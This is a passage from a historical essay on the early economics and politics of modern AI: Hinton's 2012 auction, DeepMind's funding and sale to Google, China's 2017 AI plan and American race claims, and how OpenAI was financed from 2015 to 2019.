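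American fear of China played no visible part in the auction either. Hinton hid each bidder's identity from the others. On his flight home to Beijing, Yu sat beside Li Deng, a researcher who had helped with Microsoft's bid. They talked for hours, but neither was quite sure which companies had taken part. Google may have guessed who was bidding against it, but nobody had told it that the rival was Chinese. The auction's influence on China is easier to trace. Yu believed it had convinced his superiors that deep learning would become important. According to MIT Technology Review, Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had worked on deep learning at Google and Stanford, as its chief scientist in 2014.

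Baidu's bids were level with Google's, but Hinton's preference makes a Baidu victory in the auction less likely than the bids suggest. Yu had guessed that Hinton would choose an American company, because Hinton's bad back kept him from flying to China. It would have taken a smaller change to history for Hinton to accept Baidu's earlier $12 million offer and never hold an auction. He seriously considered doing so, so this scenario passes Levy's test. Even then, the work might not have moved to China. Ng ran his laboratory for Baidu from California, where he hired Dario Amodei, who later helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

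Metz calls the auction a starting gun, and several rich companies did learn from it what their competitors would pay. The auction mattered less for the spread of the technology, because AlexNet's design was already public. At the next ImageNet contest, in 2013, most of the leading entries were networks of the same kind, from groups Google had not bought.

### How DeepMind found its money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis, a chess prodigy who had become a game designer and then a neuroscientist, wanted to build AGI. He described the plan as "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", as quoted in the newsletter AI Book Review's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company. Such talk was rare in 2010 and appealed to few investors.

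DeepMind's most important early backer was Peter Thiel, an American investor who had made his name with PayPal and Facebook. According to another *Book Review* of Mallaby's book, in the newsletter Millicosm, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders. Yudkowsky was a writer who had warned for years that a superhuman AI might destroy humanity, and Thiel helped to fund his institute. Thiel had doubts about investing in British AI, but according to a LessWrong *Book review*, the idea appealed to him partly because it was unpopular. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's worries, invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Elon Musk also bought a stake.

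By late 2012 Thiel would not invest more in DeepMind because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The LessWrong reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for that date. It looks less strange given that three of the world's largest technology companies were competing for deep learning researchers in the auction that same season. DeepMind now had to pay salaries that could compete with theirs, and it had almost no revenue. Hassabis disliked spending so much time raising money, and by 2013 he was willing to sell.

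Musk tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis refused, and Mallaby says little about why. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg and concluding that he could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google's great advantage was that it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk may have helped to bring Google in by boasting to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about his investment in DeepMind.

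The sale became public in January 2014. Reported prices ranged from $400 million to about $650 million, and most later accounts use the higher figure. DeepMind stayed in London, and Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google also agreed to create an ethics board. No Chinese company appears in these accounts of the sale.

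The LessWrong review argues that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed it was possible, though hard, for a lab like DeepMind to stay independent. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, since both companies raised their money after AlphaGo and other results had made investors more willing to believe in AGI. DeepMind's own later history is better evidence. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which also draws on Mallaby, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google. Lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, but Google refused to let it leave. An independent DeepMind could therefore have found rich backers a few years after the sale. In 2013 its options were large companies that wanted to own it and Musk, and it looked doubtful that he could raise enough money without Thiel.

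### Did people who feared AI bring it closer?

Several people feared the technology they helped to start. Legg had given talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind, Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, and Tallinn and Musk invested. Google's control of DeepMind later alarmed Musk so much that he helped found OpenAI. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, in part by helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, but he also knew the field well.

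The usual reply, that someone else would have done it, is convincing for deep learning in general. Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding for Hinton in 2012, and Google already had its own group, which had trained a network on 16,000 processor cores that year and found that it had learned to detect cats. Facebook opened an AI laboratory under LeCun in 2013. These companies could see the value of software that recognises speech and pictures without any warning about superhuman machines.

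The reply is weaker for laboratories that set out to build AGI. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and later at OpenAI, says that even DeepMind had trouble staffing the team Legg set up to work directly on AGI. So few research scientists wanted to join that the team consisted mostly of engineers. If AGI was an eccentric goal inside DeepMind eight years after its founding, probably few people were ready to found a similar company in 2010. Without DeepMind, the large companies would have developed similar skills fairly quickly, but it would have taken longer for another laboratory to set out to build AGI.

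The same essay points out that the reply is circular. Researchers who worried about AI justified their work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway, but at the leading labs that somebody was most likely another worried researcher with the same excuse. The author was there for some of this and admits to having gone along with it, which makes the testimony more credible. The criticism fits the years after 2018 much better than 2012, because Baidu and Microsoft did not bid for Hinton's company to make AI safe.

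For most of its first decade, DeepMind may have drawn talented people away from the line of research that led to ChatGPT, and it sped up that research mainly by provoking rivals. Its leaders were scientists with firm ideas about which discoveries would matter, and they believed that an AI had to learn by acting in some kind of world. According to the essay, almost all of DeepMind's work on language in 2018 and 2019 took place inside game-like simulations, and the company paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. That changed after Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and argued that text already contains much of what people have learned from the physical world. In 2020, Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

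Some people in the field accept that they made AI arrive sooner and defend having done so. They argue that if research had waited while chips kept improving, later progress would have been more sudden and harder to manage. *What just happened?* replies that they made this argument for speeding up one ingredient after another, each time assuming that a different one would hold progress back. Whoever is right about the danger, better chips would have let a group that started three years late make up part of the lost time.

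Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, and his book includes the claim that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among Americans. The LessWrong reviewer is not persuaded, and points out that Mallaby's own chapters trace the race to Musk and Altman, for reasons unconnected with China. The reviewer is right about the years up to 2014, when the quarrels were among Hassabis, Musk, Page and Zuckerberg over who should control AGI.

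### How long the delays would have been

If Krizhevsky and Sutskever had not entered the 2012 contest, another group would probably have produced a similar result within six months to two years. The Swiss group had the method, chips were getting faster, and the ImageNet contest took place every year. The estimate extends to two years because the researchers who could have done it might have stayed with smaller problems.

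A different outcome to the auction would have delayed the field by a few months at most, since other groups were copying AlexNet within a year, but it would have changed who did the work. Sutskever went from Toronto to Google and left at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI. Nobody can say with confidence where he would have gone if Baidu or Microsoft had won the auction.

If Google had not bought DeepMind, Facebook probably would have, and the research would have continued with perhaps a year's delay to the projects that needed the most computing power, such as AlphaGo. If Thiel had refused to invest in 2010 and DeepMind had never opened, a well-funded company with AGI as its stated goal might have appeared two to five years later, once AlexNet had made investors less sceptical. The direct delay to large language models would have been between nothing and about a year, because the transformer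 came from another part of Google and the first GPT models came from OpenAI. The indirect delay could have been longer, because Musk would have had much less reason to fund OpenAI as a rival if Google had not owned DeepMind.

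## China's 2017 AI plan and American claims of a race

DeepMind used Google's computing power to tackle Go, a board game that people in China have played for more than 2,500 years. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts thought professional players would keep beating machines for another decade. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017, an improved version won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen.

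### AlphaGo's effect in China

The Seoul match made AI a popular topic across China and worried its government. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised on the national AI plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, considers Lee's defeat a turning point in how China saw AI.

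Chinese military writers also paid close attention to AlphaGo. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, and the most cited and downloaded is a 2016 analysis of how AlphaGo works and how an army might use similar programs. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese army's National Defence University, who co-wrote the analysis, warned elsewhere that an army could catch up in machinery by buying new equipment, but one that fell behind in AI might never catch up because a war might not leave it enough time.

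The same study traces part of the alarm to American policy. Chinese military interest in AI began to grow in 2015, after the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a strategy for keeping America's military lead through new technology. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, and many Chinese strategists concluded that the United States was about to make AI a national strategy. China published its plan a year later. Some analysts thought it so similar to the American reports that they described China as carrying out America's strategy.

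AlphaGo probably brought the Chinese plan forward, but it did not start Chinese interest in AI. Baidu had bid for Hinton's company in 2012, and Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, write that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The government issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after Lee's defeat. *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, presents the plan as part of a 2015 campaign to spread the internet through Chinese industry. In February 2017 the government added AI to its list of scientific "megaprojects", which come with substantial funding. This was three months before Ke Jie lost, so his defeat cannot have prompted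 the decision. Without AlphaGo, China would probably still have had a national AI plan within a year or two, perhaps with more modest targets.

### What the State Council planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), published twelve days later, lists goals for three dates.

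| Year | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan |

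Ding calculates that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years to reach the first target. That implies an industry worth about 15 billion yuan in 2017, or a little over $2 billion.

Most of the plan is about putting AI to use. It proposes using AI in factories, farms, banks, hospitals, schools and courts, and in caring for China's growing number of old people. It also proposes better video analysis and biometric identification for the police, and says AI will play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. Another chapter calls for civilian and military researchers to share their work, so that AI can help commanders make decisions.

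The 2017 plan contains very little about general AI. CSET says the plan names it as a key to dominating world AI, but that is hard to find in the translation. The nearest phrase is "common AI", which appears once, in a long list of research topics in a box about basic theory. The original Chinese term is probably the one CSET translates as "general AI", though it can also mean "general-purpose AI". The plan mentions a "first-mover advantage", but in AI as a whole. Its aims include combining people and machines in systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed human levels, and research on computers modelled on the brain. The plan therefore had room for scientists who wanted to build AGI, as well as for work on farm machinery and smart glasses.

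The State Council expected the market to supply much of the money. It listed "market-dominant" among the plan's basic principles and left companies to choose technology and products. The government would support basic research, give tax relief and encourage private investors. DigiChina's translation contains targets for the industry's size but no budget, and the drafters told officials to use existing funds.

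China's actual spending is harder to establish. A month before the plan came out, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for AI, but that is the most the fund would spend, and some of the money may never reach a company. Ding also describes "guidance funds", which local governments and state-owned companies set up to invest in new businesses. These had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups by early 2018. Only part of that went to AI, so the sum for AI may well have been less than the $650 million or so that Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind. Neither figure is a national total, which would also include research grants, the megaproject and military spending.

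### How far along China was

In early 2018, Ding tried to measure the gap between the two countries. He divided a country's AI potential into four parts: chips, data, research, and commercial AI companies. For each part he looked for figures showing China's share of the world total, and he combined them into an index from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in access to data, which would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other parts for the two countries to score equally.

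He called the index a first estimate and warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers, since he could use only measures that existed for both countries. The index also covers all kinds of AI, so it is a rough guide to who could have trained a large language model. But the State Council had reached a similar judgement in its plan, where it admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

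China was strong in the kinds of AI its companies and police were already using. The State Council claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition. *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that China received about 900 patents related to facial recognition in 2017, while the United States received fewer than 150. Patent counts are weak evidence of quality, and Ding told the magazine that American anxiety about China's plans might be overblown.

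### Claims of a race in Washington

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Schmidt was presenting the State Council's targets as a forecast, although the Chinese government had just listed the reasons it might miss them. American labs still had the strongest models at the end of 2025.

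Other Americans used the threat for narrower purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate in 2018 that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition. He was testifying after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He was arguing against regulation and did not ask for money to build AGI. China really was strong in facial recognition, though his alarm looks convenient because two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to get Facebook into China.

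The armed forces and their suppliers wanted money. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired, reported in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more public money for research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

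According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though ChatGPT came out between those dates and must account for part of the increase. Scale AI, whose chief executive often warned about China, won a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022. His commercial interest doesn't make the warnings false, and Chinese labs were training large models of their own by 2021. But the new spending was mostly for military uses of AI and came after OpenAI had built GPT-3.

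Schmidt has since come to see dangers in a state-led race. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports that he, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned in 2025 that an American crash programme could provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack.

### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. The claim became public only in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published it in a long New Yorker investigation of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions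 over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the investigation the same day.

When officials asked for evidence, Altman said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied it. Officials who looked into the claim found no sign of such a project, and one told the New Yorker that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

The original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. China would have struggled to hide a similar project from foreign intelligence services and its own scientists, many of whom had studied or worked in America. The State Council's 2017 plan also doesn't look like a crash programme, since it included no budget and relied on private companies. Still, failing to find a secret project doesn't prove that there was none.

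It is less clear whether Altman believed what he said. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up. The official, as quoted, does not accuse Altman of inventing the claim, since a sales pitch can also be based on a rumour the speaker believes. Altman may have heard an exaggerated account of the July plan. Neither Kanchwala nor Landymore quotes a reply from Altman or OpenAI.

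OpenAI did respond to a related story in the same investigation. In 2017 Page Hedley, its policy and ethics adviser, presented ways to avoid an AI arms race. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, reportedly suggested instead that the company make money by playing governments against each other, perhaps through a bidding war that included China and Russia. Colleagues called this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous to be the one that did not.

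PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reported that the company called this description "ridiculous" and said its staff had only discussed in general terms how to encourage countries to cooperate. Farrow and Marantz, who had seen documents from the time, reported that the plan was real and popular with executives, who dropped it after employees talked of resigning. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said one defence OpenAI had offered was that it was talking about giving other countries the technology, not selling it. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* carried another report that the company had considered such partnerships.

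The two stories are hard to reconcile if OpenAI's leaders were mainly afraid of China, because people who expect a rival power to use AGI against them don't usually think of offering it a share. Altman and Brockman may have disagreed, or the executives may have wanted an international arrangement that would ease the rivalry. But the simplest explanation is that OpenAI needed a great deal of money in 2017, and its leaders were considering any government as a source.

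### Was China trying to build AGI?

Even if Altman was wrong about a crash programme, he could have been right that China wanted AGI. Specialists disagree about whether it did. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Their case rests partly on the fact that the Chinese government has never gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI by American methods would require.

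Much of the evidence for this reading is recent. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), for instance, is about the years since ChatGPT. But the 2017 plan also supports Sheehan, because it has chapters on factories, courts and policing but only a single phrase about "common AI".

CSET reached a different conclusion in a 2023 study by William Hannas, a former CIA expert on China, and three colleagues. They searched for scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 instead of reading policy documents. They chose a dozen areas of research that they thought could lead towards AGI, such as memory, reasoning, planning and chips that imitate neurons, and searched large journal databases for related terms in Chinese and English.

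The researchers then scored the results. A paper got two points if a specialist thought it significant, and one point each for appearing in a good journal, having national funding, being cited often and being downloaded often. The researchers treated papers with three or more points as the best examples and searched for other work by their authors. After searching further and removing off-topic papers, they had 850 papers by scientists with Chinese affiliations.

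More than 2,000 people wrote these papers, which together covered all of the chosen areas. Another 61 papers discussed AGI itself. Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, all in Beijing, appeared most often. Foreign collaborators played only a small part, and 66 papers listed American affiliations. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

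The study is good evidence that many Chinese scientists were working on problems connected with AGI, but much weaker evidence of how large the effort was. CSET's researchers set aside thousands of papers on subjects such as drones, self-driving cars and "safe cities", and they write that routine applications far outnumbered the work they were looking for. They made no similar count for the United States. They also admit that others could not reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection. CSET's headline figure of 587 papers, or 70 per cent, from five Beijing institutions may also be too high, because it is the sum of the institutions' separate totals and could count joint papers more than once.

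The CSET team looked mainly for work inspired by the brain or by human thinking, and language models were "not a specific focus". None of the twelve institutions with the most papers was a company. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, and thinks an AI has to act in the physical world. DeepMind's leaders had neglected language models for a similar reason.

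The two readings are therefore more compatible than they seem. Chinese officials mostly wanted useful applications, while a sizeable group of academics worked on AGI by several routes and gradually won government support for it. Zhu's institute opened in 2020. In 2021 Beijing's city government announced a business park for general AI, and in 2022 the national government made the institute the host of an official general AI laboratory. Altman could have correctly told officials in 2022 that the Chinese state was supporting AGI research, but he made his claim five years earlier and described a much larger effort.

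### Google or China?

If American fear of China helped to start the AI race, it should have changed what American labs did before 2022. This link would matter most at OpenAI, where the surviving evidence suggests more concern about Google than about China. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later came out in court. He wrote that since AI was probably coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

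The email dates from before OpenAI existed, and it is consistent with what Marantz told WNYC Studios after more than a hundred interviews with people close to Altman. Marantz said Altman presented China as the enemy when talking about national security and Google as the enemy when talking about business. Google was more useful for recruiting, because OpenAI could present itself as a charity standing up to a huge corporation. According to Marantz, Ilya Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. Altman aimed the pitch about China at the government, which did not provide the billions he asked for.

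Google did not behave like a company in a national race either. In December 2017, a month after Schmidt's forecast, it announced a new AI research centre in Beijing. Baidu already had its laboratory in California. Companies in both countries still saw the other country as a source of customers and researchers.

Worry about China may still have made some engineers work harder, and talk of a race may have made investors think AI was more important. But no known decision at a leading American lab before 2022 depended on these concerns. If the State Council had never published its plan, GPT-3 would probably have appeared within a few months of when it did. Fear of China had a much clearer effect on the Pentagon's budget and on the chip export controls of October 2022.

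### The bomb and the missile gap

Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project is more apt than he may have intended, because Americans overestimated their rival then too. The physicists who pressed for an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first, which was reasonable because Germany had started uranium research in 1939. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and German scientists never received nearly as many resources as the Americans did. By the end of 1944, an American team following the Allied armies through Europe had found papers that showed how little the Germans had done. The Manhattan Project continued, and only one of its physicists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have resigned on grounds of conscience.

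Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The United States still deployed a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles. CSET calls the missile gap the textbook example of how secrecy about research leads rivals to make false assumptions and then take measures against each other.

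Americans in 2017 had less excuse for misjudging their rival, because anyone could read China's plan in English by 1 August. They also had less opportunity to act on a mistake. The bomb and the missiles were government projects, so officials who believed in a German bomb or a Soviet lead could spend public money on a response. In AI, private donors and companies were paying for the leading labs, and most of them had reasons other than competition with China.

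## How OpenAI was paid for, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a charity funded by donations. By the summer of 2019 it had a commercial arm and a promise of $1 billion from Microsoft. Much of the evidence about the years between comes from two American lawsuits. In one, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, accused Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary,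 the judge appointed a mediator in July for the rest of the case, including Musk's competition-law claims.

The other lawsuit is the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, in which an important email between Microsoft executives became public.

Musk and OpenAI each chose to publish the papers that helped their own case. Musk's lawyers quoted notes of a September 2017 phone call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes more of the same notes, in which Musk asks how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation. OpenAI also blacked out parts of the emails it released. GeekWire, whose reporter went through more than 200 court documents, calls the latest batch a partial record selected to support Musk's case. Still, most of these emails and notes date from years before ChatGPT, so hindsight could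 not affect them as it could the 2026 testimony.

### Pledges and donations

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. OpenAI (2024) says in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everybody else. TechStory, using tax filings, gives a total of $133.2 million through 2021, or 13 per cent of the pledge. YC Research, named as a donor in the announcement, gave nothing. But the founders had said at the start that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the first few years, so the shortfall mattered little until they wanted far more computing power.

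Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given OpenAI $100 million. Under oath he put the figure at $38 million and admitted his mistake, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. He gave $5 million a quarter until May 2017. The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* reports that he also paid $3 million a year in rent for OpenAI's main office, which may be why some estimates of his contribution reach $44 million. In November 2017 Brockman wrote down Musk's complaint that he had supplied 70 per cent of the cash, while people whose names were on the website had not contributed. OpenAI depended heavily on Musk for two years, but other donors then took his place, and his share over the charity's whole history was only about 30 per cent.

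OpenAI would probably have opened without Musk, but as a smaller and less famous laboratory. Before Musk proposed the larger figure, Altman and Brockman thought they could raise $100 million, and other donors eventually gave nearly that much. Musk's fame also helped. Brockman testified that he could not have called Microsoft's chief executive himself, as Musk did in 2017, but that Musk's reputation put off some recruits while attracting others.

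A good part of the other money came from people who worried about AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), which advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz on his giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. This was far more than it had recommended for any other group in its work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. It expected to gain more from influencing how a leading lab handled safety than from the research the grant would fund. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

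Critics have since asked whether this grant sped up the technology that Open Philanthropy feared. It made up almost a quarter of everything OpenAI's charity raised. It also arrived two months before Musk stopped his payments of $20 million a year, and made their loss easier to absorb. But Open Philanthropy noted at the time that OpenAI had significant other income. Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have asked its other donors for more or sought investors before 2019. It might have dropped an expensive experiment or two in the meantime, and nobody can tell whether one of those would have mattered.

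### Cheap computing from Amazon and Microsoft

OpenAI got most of its early computing power at a steep discount. According to an internal Microsoft presentation of August 2016, Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. Within hours of OpenAI's launch announcement, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had noticed Amazon's name in it and asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?"

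The Amazon contract was due for renewal in September 2016, and Altman was tired of the publicity that Amazon wanted in exchange. He negotiated a similar deal with Microsoft. OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million of computing, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Altman described the difference to Musk as a $50 million donation over three years and asked whether he minded the switch. Musk replied that he slightly preferred Microsoft, because he thought Amazon's Jeff Bezos was "a bit of a tool" and Nadella was not.

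Microsoft's $50 million subsidy was more than Musk gave in cash, although the figure is based on list prices and the computing cost Microsoft less to provide. In return, Microsoft hoped to win over a well-known customer and draw attention to the GPUs in Azure, its cloud computing service. At this scale, OpenAI did not depend on any one supplier. The lab had only 55 employees in July 2017, and two of the world's largest cloud companies were competing to subsidise it.

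### The bill grows

In 2017 the founders concluded that donations would never be enough. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's head of research, explained why in emails later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). In the past, he wrote, a large company could run more experiments than a university but not much bigger ones. Then engineers learned to make hundreds of chips work together, so a single experiment could be a hundred times larger than one machine could handle in the same time. A lab now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware to compete.

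Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected to pay at most $12 million for them and $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. At that price per chip, Google Brain's GPUs would have cost around $270 million, twice what donors ever gave to OpenAI. He thought somebody could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, but OpenAI would have to increase its spending exponentially to get there.

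He was right that computing would decide who could compete, but he expected results too soon. He thought robotics would be "completely solved" by 2020. Like Brockman, he also believed that the way to AGI was self-play, in which programs improve by competing against copies of themselves. OpenAI was testing this on Dota 2, a team video game, and as late as January 2018 Brockman told Musk that self-play was OpenAI's "credible path". OpenAI therefore went looking for billions of dollars before it had a language model worth enlarging. Its founders had come to believe through their work on Dota 2 that AI improves with scale, and they later applied that belief to text.

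China came up once in the published emails about funding. On 21 July 2017, the day after the State Council released its AI plan, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about it to Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and added, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed, and outlined a path in which OpenAI would become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project later. The exchange fits with Altman's attempt that year to get money from American officials by warning them about China. But Musk was worried about theft, and he, Brockman and Sutskever had begun to doubt the nonprofit structure at least a week before the plan appeared. The price of computing had already given them a reason to change it.

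### Musk's terms and his departure

By September 2017 all the founders were willing to create a for-profit company, but they disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On 20 September they wrote to him that they had been considering a final commitment the day before, when they realised that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied within ten minutes that he would give no more money until they either left or committed themselves to the nonprofit.

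Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs during the dispute. Musk then proposed to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, with an initial budget of $1 billion. For a few weeks the founders also considered raising $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, and Musk at first approved. In late January 2018 he changed his mind and told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the following month.

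The founders nearly took the other option, so this is one of the more plausible points at which history could have gone differently. A company under Musk's control would have had more money, sooner, but it is doubtful that it would have spent it on language models. Brockman testified that Musk called an early chat program stupid when an employee demonstrated it, and that Brockman feared Tesla's self-driving project would absorb any AGI research done there. Brockman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit when he testified, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat. But OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla, and if the founders had agreed to the merger, some of the people who later built the GPT models would probably have left.

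### Microsoft turns down a bigger deal

Musk had already tried to get the extra computing from Microsoft. In June 2017 he phoned Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, and came away thinking there was "a good chance they will do it". On 11 August OpenAI's program beat top players at a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and Nadella congratulated Altman. Altman then asked for help with the full five-against-five game, which he told Nadella would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI. It would take "huge amounts of compute, probably something like $300MM at Azure list prices", and OpenAI could pay for only some of it.

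Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella that the cost made Altman's proposal a "non-starter". According to Windows Central, he calculated that the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently another way. Zander thought that Musk and Altman would attract attention to Azure and that such a demanding customer would force his engineers to improve it, but he was not willing to "take a complete bath" for those benefits.

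The emails continued until January 2018, and the executives had doubts about more than the price. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he conceded that OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's teams or its other customers were. Harry Shum, the head of Microsoft's AI research, had visited about a year before and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough in AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

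Eric Horvitz, another senior scientist, had suggested to Brockman that they work together on AI that would extend people's abilities instead of beating them at games. Brockman was friendly but did not seem very interested. Horvitz suspected that the Dota project existed to show how thoroughly AI could defeat humans, because Musk wanted people to fear it.

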